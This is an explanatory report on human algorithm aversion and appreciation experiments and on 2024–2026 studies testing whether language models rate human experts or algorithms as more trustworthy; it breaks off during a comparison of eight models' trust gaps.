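# Do findings on human algorithm aversion predict how language-model agents weigh human and machine advice?

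## What did the human experiments measure?

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give a machine's advice less weight than the same or worse advice from a human. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than the same advice from a human. Psychologists and marketing researchers have found both in people. Since 2024, a few research groups have looked for them in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

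The question matters in practice because language models now often work as agents. An LLM agent is a language model connected to tools, data and other programs so that it can carry out a task in several steps. It receives human input from users' instructions and expert opinions, and machine input from forecasting software, search tools and other LLMs. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses a treatment and can defer to either a doctor or a specialised algorithm. If the AI favours one of them for reasons other than accuracy, the patient may get worse treatment.

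Most of the concepts in this field come from three studies of people, one from 2015 and two from 2019. Bo and colleagues adapted two of these studies for LLMs. In this report, the judge is the person or model that receives advice and makes the final decision. The adviser is the human or machine that provides the advice, which may be a prediction, answer or recommendation. The source label is the wording used to tell the judge who produced an input, such as "algorithm" or "another participant".

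### Betting on a forecaster after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied when people choose a human forecaster over an algorithm, which usually leads to worse forecasts. By "algorithm" they mean any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting. They cite the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review of 20 forecasting studies, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, in which formulas beat human forecasters. They also cite a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies, in which formulas outperformed people by 10% on average.

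In their first study, 361 participants at the Wharton School's behavioural lab played the part of an admissions officer for an MBA programme. They read data on real past applicants, including test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast each applicant's later success as a percentile of the class. "Success" combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and progress at work two years after graduation. The researchers had also built a statistical model that made the same forecasts from the same data. They assigned participants at random to four conditions:

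- control: participants saw no forecasts before the main choice;
- human: participants made 15 forecasts and learned the true percentile after each one;
- model: participants saw 15 forecasts by the statistical model, each with the true percentile;
- model-and-human: participants made 15 forecasts and after each one saw their own figure, the statistical model's figure and the truth.

All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the statistical model's would determine their bonus in ten more rounds. This was the choice the study was about, and participants made it once for all ten rounds. Each forecast that counted earned $1 if it fell within 5 percentiles of the truth.

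The statistical model was the better choice in every condition. Its forecasts correlated with the real outcomes at .53, compared with .16 for the participants' forecasts, and relying on it would have earned the average participant in the first study $1.78 instead of $1.38. Participants who had seen the model forecast still chose it significantly less often than participants who had not. Seeing a human forecast did not significantly lower the share who chose the human, although the human errors were larger.

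Dietvorst and colleagues then ran two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 participants, that replaced the MBA applicants with US states, which participants ranked from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers. The participants' average error was nearly double the statistical model's, a much wider gap than in the MBA task, but seeing the model perform still made them less likely to bet on it. The same drop appeared in another study, where 354 participants chose between the model's forecasts and a different person's, so attachment to one's own forecasts cannot fully explain the effect. A further 206 participants all saw both sets of MBA forecasts under one of three payment rules. Participants were reluctant to choose the model under all three, most strongly when the rules paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth.

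Across the five studies, 741 participants saw both the human and the statistical model make forecasts, and for 610 of them (83%) the model had the smaller average error. In three of the four studies with a comparison group, even participants who had seen the model do better chose it significantly less often than people who had never seen it forecast. In the fourth, the smaller airline study, the difference was not significant (p = .11).

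The drop is not always large. In the bigger airline study, among people who thought the statistical model was likelier than they were to get a rank exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Most of those who saw the model err still bet on it, so "aversion" here means choosing it less often, not necessarily rejecting it.

### Moving an estimate towards advice

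A bet is a blunt measure, because it records only which side a person took. Research on advice more often uses the judge-adviser set-up, which dates from work by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley in 1995. The judge makes a first estimate, receives the adviser's estimate, and then makes a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

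weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first estimates 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 120. The judge has moved 20 of the 40 units towards the advice, so the weight given to the advice is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. Staying at 100 would give a weight of 0, and moving to 140 would give a weight of 1. Moving away from the advice, to 90 for example, would give a negative weight. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, counted weights below 0 as 0 and weights above 1 as 1.

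People underuse advice in general. To be accurate, a judge who hears from one randomly chosen peer should usually average the two estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.5, but Logg and colleagues report that people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way toward the advice. We therefore can't tell whether a low weight on a machine's advice reflects algorithm aversion without knowing how much weight the same people give to a human's. Some definitions leave out this comparison. For example, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) defines the term as an unwillingness to accept advice or decisions made by algorithms, although its experiment does vary whether participants learn that an answer came from a human or an algorithm.

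Logg and colleagues made the comparison directly. In their basic design, every participant received the same number as advice, and only the source label differed. Both labels were accurate because the number was an average of earlier participants' estimates, and averaging is a simple algorithm. In the first experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph. He weighed 164 pounds and the advice was 163. The other tasks were closer to matters of taste. Participants predicted where a song would place on that week's Billboard "Hot 100" chart, and how attractive, funny and enjoyable as a dinner companion a described person would find someone in a photograph.

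| Task | Participants | Human label | Machine label | Weight, human label | Weight, machine label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | 202 | average of past participants | algorithm using past participants' estimates | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chart position of songs | 215 | aggregate of 275 participants | algorithm | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 people | algorithm | 0.26 | 0.38 |
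| The photograph again, with students | 102 | another participant | algorithm | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| A visual estimate, with the source explained | 671 | one of 314 past participants, picked at random | algorithm based on 314 participants | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The machine label raised the weight people gave the advice by 0.10 to 0.16 in every row. Logg and colleagues showed the materials of the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, many of them from a mailing list for the study of judgment and decision making. On average, the researchers predicted the opposite, that people would give the human advice 0.14 more weight.

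People can show appreciation in this sense and still give an algorithm too little weight. In the last experiment of the table, participants knew that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates, while the human advice was one person's guess. Logg and colleagues argue that the accurate response was to adopt the algorithm's estimate outright, which means giving it a weight of 1. Participants gave it a weight of about a third. This was more than they gave the human advice, but it fell further short of the ideal.

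Two further experiments replaced the graded measure with a choice. In one, 52 students chose whose advice to see before re-estimating the man's weight, and 39 (75%) chose the algorithm over another participant. In the other, 403 online participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus in the airline task, before making any estimate themselves. Among those choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, as did 66% of those choosing between an algorithm and their own estimate.

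Logg and colleagues collected 226 definitions of "algorithm" from students in one of the experiments and from an MBA class. About 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. So the machine adviser in this work, as in that of Dietvorst and colleagues, was something like a formula. An LLM agent may instead receive advice from another LLM, which writes in sentences and can argue for its answer, so the human findings may not extend to that case.

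### Rating trust, task by task

In the third study, *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) asked people to rate their trust in humans and in algorithms on 26 tasks, and ranked the tasks by how objective each one seemed. They defined an objective task as one that involves quantifiable, measurable facts, and a subjective task as one that is open to interpretation and rests more on opinion or intuition. Analysing data and giving directions ranked near the objective end, and recommending a film or a piece of music ranked near the subjective end.

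The measure is the trust gap, which is the rating given to the human minus the rating given to the algorithm. A positive gap means aversion and a negative gap means appreciation. For example, if people rated a doctor at 80 and an algorithm at 65 for some task, the gap would be 15. In the original study, each participant rated only one kind of adviser, so the gap is the difference between two groups' ratings. Bo and colleagues, who later put the same questions to LLMs, report that the human participants were averse in 77% of the tasks (20 of 26).

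In a summary for marketers, *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), Castelo and colleagues write that people considered algorithms better than expert humans at analysing data and giving directions, but worse at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners. A single figure for "trust in algorithms" would average over these differences, so it would depend heavily on which tasks the researcher chose.

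Participants who gave the ratings received no advice, saw no forecast and had no money at stake. Castelo and colleagues therefore also ran real advertisements for either human or algorithmic advice and counted clicks. For dating advice, the click rates were 2.1% for the human version and 0.5% for the algorithmic one. For financial advice they were 1.8% and 1.6%, which the researchers treat as no difference. Clicking on an advertisement is a small commitment, but it is actual behavior, and it followed the same division between subjective and objective matters as the ratings.

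### Saying and doing

Economists call the ratings stated preferences, meaning whom the judge says it trusts, and the clicks revealed preferences, meaning whom the judge actually follows, bets on or chooses. The two often differ. Bo and colleagues mention research in which house buyers said they wanted larger lots and then bought smaller ones, and other work in which physicians did not always prescribe the treatments they preferred.

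The trust ratings collected by Castelo and colleagues are stated preferences. The bets in the work of Dietvorst and colleagues are revealed preferences, and so is the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moved toward the advice, not what they think of the adviser. Dietvorst and colleagues also asked the same participants to rate their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. Participants who had seen the statistical model perform rated it about the same as the human, which alone would suggest near indifference, but most of them still bet on the human.

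With a language model, a researcher obtains a stated preference by asking for a trust rating and a revealed preference by presenting a decision. Both responses are generated text, and Bo and colleagues caution that they do not show that an LLM holds preferences. They prefer to speak of preferences embedded in the text. The distinction between stated and revealed preferences still matters in practice, because a user who asks a chatbot whom to trust receives the rating, while a user who hands it the whole task is affected by its choice.

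### Why aversion and appreciation do not contradict each other

Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people avoid algorithms, and four years later Logg and colleagues reported that people prefer them. Both findings can be true because the experiments tested different situations. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants chose the algorithm less often after seeing an error history, which is a record of the adviser's past predictions and their outcomes. Logg and colleagues measured how participants reacted to a source label when they had no such record.

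The control conditions of the 2015 studies connect the two. Participants there had no error history either, and Logg and colleagues point out that these people chose the algorithm more often than the human, or were indifferent between them. The confidence ratings from the first MBA study show the same shift:

| Condition in the first MBA study | Confidence in the statistical model (1 to 5) | Confidence in the human (1 to 5) |
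|---|---|---|
| Control: no forecasts seen | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Model-and-human: both seen | 2.63 | 2.66 |

People began with more confidence in the machine than in the human. Seeing the machine err removed that difference, while their confidence in the human hardly changed. Logg and colleagues also tested the link in their own airline experiment, using the 2015 study's materials but only the condition in which participants did not see a record of performance. In that experiment, 66% chose the algorithm over themselves. Logg and colleagues object, with some justification, that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, when its claim is about what happens after people see an algorithm err.

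The same distinction applies to tests of LLMs. An experimenter who gives a model only a label is testing for the effect that Logg and colleagues found. To test for the effect that Dietvorst and colleagues found, the experimenter has to show some models an error history and withhold it from others, or at least vary its contents. A model could match people on one test and differ from them on the other.

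The studies also differ in ways that make it unsafe to compare the size of their effects. A bet is an all-or-nothing choice, whereas weight of advice can measure a small shift. The human alternative to the algorithm varied too. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies it was usually the participant's own forecast and once another participant's, while in the label experiments described above it was another participant or a crowd of them. Only Castelo and colleagues compared the algorithm with a human expert, and for the full set of 26 tasks they collected only ratings.

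## When do people prefer the machine's advice?

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies by converting them to a common unit, usually Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. A random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group about 56% of the time when d is 0.2, and about 64% of the time when d is 0.5. Two large meta-analyses appeared in 2025, and in both, a positive d means that people favoured the machine and a negative d means that they favoured the human. This is the reverse of the trust gap, where a positive number means aversion.

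### The average across studies

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI, with 76,142 participants in total. The average effect was d = −0.21, a mild aversion. But responses varied with the subject area and with the name that researchers gave the AI, so the average is a poor guide to what any single experiment will find. Zehnle and colleagues argue that the resistance depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

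In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to find out when people prefer AI and when they prefer humans. They predicted that people would prefer AI only when it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task doesn't seem to need personalisation, meaning attention to one individual's circumstances. The average effect was d = 0.27 in those contexts, in favour of AI, and d = −0.50 in all others, in favour of humans.

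According to a summary by the MIT Sloan business school, a group of coders rated each context for AI's capability and for the need to personalise. Its examples of tasks where people tend to prefer AI are predicting a product's future sales and estimating a painting's art period. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. The figures below leave out eight outliers. The result of a new study of the same kind should fall within the 80% prediction interval four times out of five.

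| Context, as the coders rated it | Average d | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personalisation unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| AI more capable, personalisation necessary | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| AI less capable, personalisation necessary | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| AI less capable, personalisation unnecessary | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Even in the contexts most favourable to AI, a new study could easily find a mild aversion. The framework also warrants some caution because the capability ratings came from coders, not from the experiments' participants. In addition, all the articles in the supplement's list date from 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, or earlier, so the "AI" in these studies was mostly forecasting software, recommendation systems, automated aids and robots.

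Qin and colleagues also found that appreciation was stronger in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour, and stronger when each participant saw only one adviser, human or machine, than when participants compared the two. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. This is a correlation between countries, but it does not fit the idea that aversion simply fades as people get used to computers.

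Another meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents*, covers 287 effect sizes from over 119,000 people. It examines what makes people accept AI, both as a tool and as an agent that acts partly on its own, and also identifies capability as one of the key characteristics.

### The task

The trust ratings collected by Castelo and colleagues suggest that people trust algorithms more on objective tasks than on subjective ones. *Who is the Expert?* (Hou and Jung, 2021) reviews other marketing research, by Longoni and Cian, with a similar result. People preferred an algorithm's recommendation when they wanted something useful and a human's when they wanted something enjoyable. Hou and Jung add that when Castelo and colleagues made a task seem more objective, aversion to the algorithm shrank to indifference at best.

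Logg and colleagues found no such pattern in how far people moved their estimates toward the advice. Labelling the advice as a machine's had about the same effect when people guessed a man's weight from a photograph (d = 0.42) as when they predicted romantic attraction (d = 0.44), the most subjective topic the researchers could think of.

The meta-analysis gives some support to those who doubt that people favour machines for analytical work. Thirteen coders rated how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each of its 93 decision contexts involved. In the supplementary analyses, where positive values indicate appreciation, the average was −0.20 for analytical contexts that needed no personalisation and 0.08 for less analytical ones, although the difference was not significant. The coders' ratings of AI's capability separated the studies much better. Where they thought AI more capable,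 the averages were 0.18 for emotional contexts and 0.07 for unemotional ones. Where they thought it less capable, the averages were −0.50 and −0.53.

This suggests that a task's objectivity matters mainly when it changes how well people expect the machine to perform. It does not refute Castelo and colleagues, because an "analytical" task is not quite the same as an "objective" one.

A newer experiment by Antoniou found no aversion for either objective or subjective questions. Participants judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct. Some participants saw objective questions and others saw subjective ones, and the answers were labelled as coming from either human economists or AI chatbots. Participants did not systematically favour the answers labelled as human.

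### The wording of the labels

Hou and Jung noticed that the human adviser was usually a physician, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person" in earlier studies that found aversion, and another participant in those that found appreciation. This suggests that people's preference depends on how competent each adviser seems. An exception among Bigman and Gray's nine studies of moral decisions by machines supports the same explanation. Most of the nine found aversion, but people preferred the computer in the ninth, which described a system called HealthComp as having a 95% success rate and a Dr Jones as having a 75% success rate.

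Hou and Jung ran two nearly identical experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to test whether descriptions alone can produce either result. Participants answered questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Some questions were analytical, such as the length of a red line in a picture, and others were creative, such as how many people out of 100 would find one painting more creative than another. Participants then saw a suggestion and gave a final answer. The software set each suggestion 6 to 9 points above or below the participant's first answer, so the advice was about equally far from that answer whatever its label.

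In the first experiment, the advisers were "another Mturker" and an "AI", and both had supposedly scored higher than most participants in an earlier experiment. Participants moved 0.57 of the way toward the AI's suggestions and 0.45 of the way toward the human's. In the second, the human advisers were a group of experts with years of experience in art education and creativity, and the machine was an algorithm that aggregated several Mturkers' responses. Participants moved 0.58 of the way toward the experts' suggestions and 0.45 of the way toward the algorithm's. The new descriptions and accompanying pictures had changed people's response from algorithm appreciation to algorithm aversion.

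The type of question, analytical or creative, made no significant difference overall in either experiment. In the second, the preference for the experts initially appeared only on analytical questions, but a more robust test did not confirm that contrast.

After each set of questions, participants rated the adviser's "expert power" (influence that comes from knowledge or competence) on a scale from 3 to 21. The AI scored 15.4 and the other Mturker 12.4, while the group of experts scored 16.6 and the algorithm 13.2. Once Hou and Jung accounted for these ratings, the label had no significant effect of its own. This fits the idea that people follow whoever seems more competent. But participants gave the ratings after deciding how far to follow the advice, so the ratings may partly reflect those decisions.

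In a third experiment, Hou and Jung compared six labels on analytical questions. Each participant saw one human label and one machine label.

| Source label | Human or machine | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Group of experts with years of experience | human | 0.69 |
| AI that scored higher than most participants | machine | 0.61 |
| Computer, picked at random from an earlier experiment | machine | 0.56 |
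| Algorithm that aggregates several Mturkers' responses | machine | 0.51 |
| Person, picked at random from an earlier experiment | human | 0.44 |
| Another Mturker who scored higher than most participants | human | 0.41 |

Humans and machines had about the same influence on average across all the labels (0.52 and 0.56, not a significant difference). Hou and Jung then tested the labels in pairs, as if each pair were a separate study. A study comparing the AI with either the Mturker or the person would have shown appreciation, one comparing the algorithm with the experts would have shown aversion, and one comparing the AI with the experts would have been inconclusive.

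Most of this variation comes from the human labels, whose values range from 0.41 to 0.69, compared with 0.51 to 0.61 for the machine labels. After correction for the number of comparisons, the only significant differences were between the experts and the two ordinary humans. A study's result may therefore depend more on which human adviser it uses than on which machine.

Giving both advisers the same description does not solve the problem. In one comparison, an AI and an Mturker were both described as having "scored higher than most", and people still gave the AI's advice more weight. The result was inconclusive in another comparison, where a computer and a person were both described as "randomly picked". Hou and Jung conclude that a word such as "AI" or "person" already suggests some level of competence, so no pair of labels is neutral.

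A weakness of the experiments is that Hou and Jung discarded about two thirds of the participants, leaving 47, 36 and 129 people. They did this partly because many participants had moved the answer slider seemingly at random, and they preregistered the exclusion rules for the first experiment. But one of the rules removed people whose answers moved too far past the advice or away from it, so participants were selected partly on how they responded to advice, which is what the experiments were measuring.

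### The judge's expertise and confidence

People who know a subject well tend to take less advice about it. Logg and colleagues compared 70 professionals who worked on US national security with 301 members of the public. Both groups guessed the man's weight from the photograph and forecast three events, such as whether the United Kingdom would formally start leaving the European Union before July 2017. The researchers labeled the forecasting advice as coming from either an algorithm or the average of forecasters in a tournament.

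The professionals gave less weight than members of the public to advice of any kind (d = 0.60). The public gave the algorithm more weight than the humans, whereas the professionals heavily discounted both. This difference between the groups was statistically significant but small (d = 0.23). Because the professionals also discounted the human forecasters, they showed little appreciation of the algorithm rather than aversion in the strict sense. Discounting the advice hurt their accuracy. When the advice was labelled as human, the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate, but when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, the public's forecasts were more accurate.

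An expert's response can also depend on what the machine recommends. According to *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, an AI's advice to invest had no significant effect on investment experts' evaluations. The experts believed that such a recommendation required tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to put into words, and that an AI could not use it effectively. The advice led them to re-examine the investment, and they often ended up disagreeing with the AI. They were more likely to accept its advice when it recommended something other than investing. Advice from humans did not produce this asymmetry.

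Feeling like an expert can reduce people's reliance on a machine, even if they aren't one. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gave 249 people multiple-choice questions in logical reasoning, along with an AI system's advice. Participants who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate. Those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, though the gain was small and not statistically significant. Those who had underestimated themselves got worse at judging when to rely on it, perhaps because they now felt superior to the AI. The experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether these people would have given a human's advice more weight.

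Whether people prefer an algorithm depends on whether the alternative is their own judgement or someone else's, and self-confidence also helps to explain why. When Logg and colleagues let people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, fewer chose the algorithm over themselves than over another participant. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in the two groups, at 3.72 and 3.80, but confidence in the human averaged 2.86 when the human was themselves and 2.53 when it was someone else. In studies that compare an algorithm only with the participant's own judgement, self-confidence can therefore look like a dislike of machines.

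### Whether the judge has seen errors

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people bet on an algorithm less often after seeing it make mistakes. According to Hou and Jung's review of later work, this effect is weaker when people can modify the algorithm or believe that it can learn.

Other evidence contradicts algorithm aversion. In the 1990s, Dijkstra and colleagues gave people logic problems with an argument attributed to either an expert system or a human. Participants agreed more with the argument when it was attributed to the expert system. Logg and colleagues report that this preference persisted even after people saw the system err.

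The 2015 paper proposed that people lose confidence in an algorithm after its errors faster than they lose confidence in themselves after their own. Wilson Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* tested this in a field study of 221,000 decisions about insulin doses and found the opposite, with patients reducing their use of the algorithm less, not more, after it erred. The difference in settings may matter, because participants in the 2015 experiments made a single choice for all the remaining rounds, while insulin patients choose doses repeatedly and can return to the algorithm at any time.

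People also make many real decisions without a record of the adviser's past errors. Logg and colleagues point out that the accuracy of a financial or geopolitical forecast may not be known for years. An employer who hires one candidate never learns how the others would have performed. In such cases people can judge the advice only by the adviser's label and description.

### Experiments with AI advisers in 2026

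Three experiments published in 2026 update the human evidence. None isolates the effect of the source label as cleanly as Logg and colleagues did, but two used advice from real language models.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

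Participants rated the LLM as more rational (d = 0.98) and more trustworthy (d = 0.92) than the human advisers, and they found its advice more convincing (d = 0.91). These effects are much larger than the average of 0.27 that Qin and colleagues found in the contexts most favourable to AI. But donations did not differ significantly. People gave an average of £25.8 after talking to the LLM, £28.3 after talking to a human and £30.4 with no advice.

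This may be because advisers who suggested an amount suggested almost the same one, £36.7 for the LLM and £35.9 for the humans. The ratings do not isolate the effect of the label, because the LLM wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the human advisers, and affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed that they had, although the main results were the same among those who believed it.

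Maier and colleagues also asked the LLM the donation question directly, outside any conversation. It gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, far more than it recommended to people in the chats. They warn that attitudes researchers elicit from a model in isolation may not carry over to real conversations. The same caution applies to any test that asks a model out of context whose advice it trusts.

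Not every study matches the null result for donations. Maier and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Babin and Chauhan in which people playing economic games preferred human advice to AI advice, and the human advice led to more prosocial behaviour.

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 participants play city managers in an online game and make forecasts, such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The researchers fixed the advice in advance and labelled it as coming from an "enterprise AI" run by the city, a "personal AI" assistant or a human expert. They calculated in two ways how much weight participants gave the advice.

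| Source label | Pooled weight (95% interval) | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The pooled weights put the enterprise AI first, and the averages put the human expert first. The methods disagree because they treat large and small disagreements differently. The average takes the weight of advice in each round, leaves out rounds in which the advice was within five units of the first forecast, and counts the remaining rounds equally. The pooled weight is the single number that best fits all the rounds together:

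pooled weight = sum of (gap × movement) ÷ sum of (gap × gap)

Here the gap is the distance from the first forecast to the advice, and the movement is how far the final forecast shifted toward the advice. Suppose one participant is 100 units from the advice and moves 80, while another is 10 units away and moves 1. Their individual weights are 0.8 and 0.1, which average 0.45. The pooled weight is (8,000 + 10) ÷ (10,000 + 100), or about 0.79, because the participant with the larger gap contributes nearly all of both sums.

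This experiment therefore does not support ranking the three advisers. The intervals overlap heavily, and all participants met the advisers in the same order and on different tasks, so the order or the tasks could have caused the differences. The results do show that the choice of formula can turn apparent appreciation into apparent aversion when the sample is small.

In later rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 50.7% of rounds with a four-character code and 24.6% of rounds with a ten-character code. Twenty of the 69 participants obtained it in none of the ten rounds that required a code. Weight of advice measures only how much people use advice they have seen, so it can overstate a source's influence when getting the advice takes effort.

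In the third experiment, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Do People Follow AI Advice?*) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. The participants then saw a portfolio that they knew an AI system had recommended, and could revise their own. Each was randomly shown either an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a conservative one from GPT-4o. The researchers ran the experiment in spring 2024, so both models are now old.

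Choi and colleagues measured how much of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in people's final choices. They placed every portfolio on a line, with the conservative recommendation at 0 and the aggressive one at 1, and compared the two groups' average final positions. The groups would have ended up 1 apart if everyone had followed the advice exactly, and about 0 apart if everyone had ignored it. The actual difference was about 0.37, which is close to the 30 to 35% that people typically move toward advice from other people, although the measures are not identical.

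In Choi and colleagues' experiment, 81% of participants revised their portfolios. Nearly all of those moved toward the AI's recommendation, covering about half the distance on average. A short explanation of the AI's reasoning made no detectable difference. People who wrongly believed that their own portfolio was better than the AI's on every count revised as much as others did, but less of their change was toward the AI's recommendation. This resembles He and colleagues' finding about people who overestimate their own performance. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, and Choi and colleagues state that it is not a direct test of algorithm aversion.

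### What the human findings predict for a model

The human findings lead to predictions about a language model acting as the judge. The closest measures of a model's expertise are its accuracy without advice and its confidence in its first answer, though neither is an exact equivalent of human expertise. The prediction about error history is the least certain because the laboratory and field evidence conflict.

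| Condition | Finding in people | Prediction for a model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Appreciation where AI seems more capable and personalisation unnecessary (d = 0.27), aversion elsewhere (d = −0.50) | It favours the algorithm for tasks such as sales forecasts and the human for tasks such as dating advice |
| Adviser's expertise | Weight of 0.69 for human experts, 0.51 to 0.61 for machines, 0.41 to 0.44 for ordinary people | It follows a human expert more than an algorithm, and an algorithm more than an ordinary person |
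| Judge's competence | Professionals discount all advice, and people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI | A more accurate or more confident model gives less weight to every adviser, with a smaller difference between labels |
| Error history | In the laboratory, people choose an algorithm less often after seeing it err; insulin patients show the opposite pattern | It chooses the algorithm less often after seeing its errors, even if the algorithm was more accurate than the human |

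## Do models say they trust human experts more?

In 2024, language models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms on most tasks, much as people had. When researchers repeated the test with newer models in January 2026, the average gap had almost disappeared, although the models still favoured humans on subjective tasks.

### What the researchers asked

Bo and colleagues used the 26 tasks that Castelo and colleagues had given people, and added estimating air traffic, from the 2015 betting experiments. They listed the tasks in a prompt and asked the model how much it would trust each of two advisers, from 1 (no trust) to 100 (high trust). The advisers were "an algorithm" and a human expert suited to the task, such as a pilot for piloting a plane, a cardiologist for diagnosing a disease or a radio DJ for recommending music. They didn't tell the model how well either adviser performed.

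In the sample response that Bo and colleagues printed, the model rated its trust in a journalist to write a news article at 75 and in an algorithm at 70. The trust gap of 5 indicates mild algorithm aversion. For recommending a marketing strategy, it rated a marketer at 70 and an algorithm at 80, and the gap of −10 indicates mild appreciation.

Each model rated every task 100 times. The researchers shuffled the order of the tasks and of the two advisers, because a model's answer can depend on what comes first. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 language models with people on 258 psychology experiments and found that a model's repeated answers to the same question vary very little, so 100 answers from one model are not like answers from 100 people. With so little variation, even a small gap between the two advisers' ratings can be statistically significant. Significance then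 shows that the model gives the rating consistently, not that the gap is large.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*Does GPT Distrust Algorithms?* (Bo, Mok and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results, which came from an earlier version of the experiment. It compared the trust gaps of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with those of the people in the 2019 study.

| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
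| Share of tasks with significant aversion | 77% | 85% | 77% |
| Tasks where the gap has the same sign as people's | | 22 of 26 (85%) | 21 of 26 (81%) |
| Correlation with people's gaps across tasks | | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the gap and the task's objectivity | −0.27 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| Task with the largest gap | writing a news article (42) | playing the piano (67.8) | hiring and firing (44.3) |

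The sign matches are weak evidence. People were averse to algorithms in 20 of the 26 tasks, so a model that favoured the human on every task would match the sign of people's preference at least 20 times. GPT-3.5 beat that figure by at most two tasks, and GPT-4 by one.

The correlation is a better test because it measures whether the model's gap tends to be larger on the tasks where people's gap is larger. Suppose people's gaps on three tasks are 30, 10 and −10. A model with gaps of 20, 20 and 20 matches two of the three signs, and so does a model with gaps of 50, 30 and 10. Only the second model's gaps vary across tasks as people's do, so its correlation with people is 1, while the first model's is undefined because its gaps are all the same. The correlation doesn't show that the second model is much more averse than people are, so the average gap has to be checked separately.

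Both models did resemble people on this better test. GPT-4's correlation of 0.75 means that a straight-line prediction from the human gaps accounts for about 56% of the variation in its gaps (0.75 squared). For GPT-3.5, the figure is about 37%.

The prediction about domains also held, with some qualification. GPT-4 trusted the algorithm significantly more than the human for predicting the weather, analysing data and giving directions, which people rate as fairly objective, and for estimating air traffic, which people had not rated. But objectivity explains only a small part of the match between people's trust gaps and GPT-4's. If the gaps had nothing else in common, they would correlate at no more than about 0.07 (0.27 × 0.27). The models had evidently learned something more specific about which jobs people want a human to do.

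### Eight models in mid-2024

Bo and colleagues then gave the prompt with named experts to eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, one smaller and one larger model from each of four families. They collected these results in mid-2024 and published them in 2026.

| Family | Smaller model | Mean trust gap | Larger model | Mean trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.61 | GPT-4 Turbo | 10.90 |
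| Llama 3 | 8B | 30.68 | 70B | 26.74 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 27.97 | 70B | 19.95 |
| Claude 3 | Haiku | 17.41 | Sonnet | 5.14 |

These figures come from the paper's chart. The text attributes the largest gap, 30.68, to the larger Llama 3 model, but the paper's averages for small and large models (21.16 and 15.68) match only the chart's figures.

All eight averages were significantly above zero, and five of the models favoured the human significantly on all 27 tasks. On this measure, those five were more consistently averse to algorithms than people were. Counting how often their gaps had the same sign as the human gaps would be useless, because the count would depend only on how many of the human gaps were positive.

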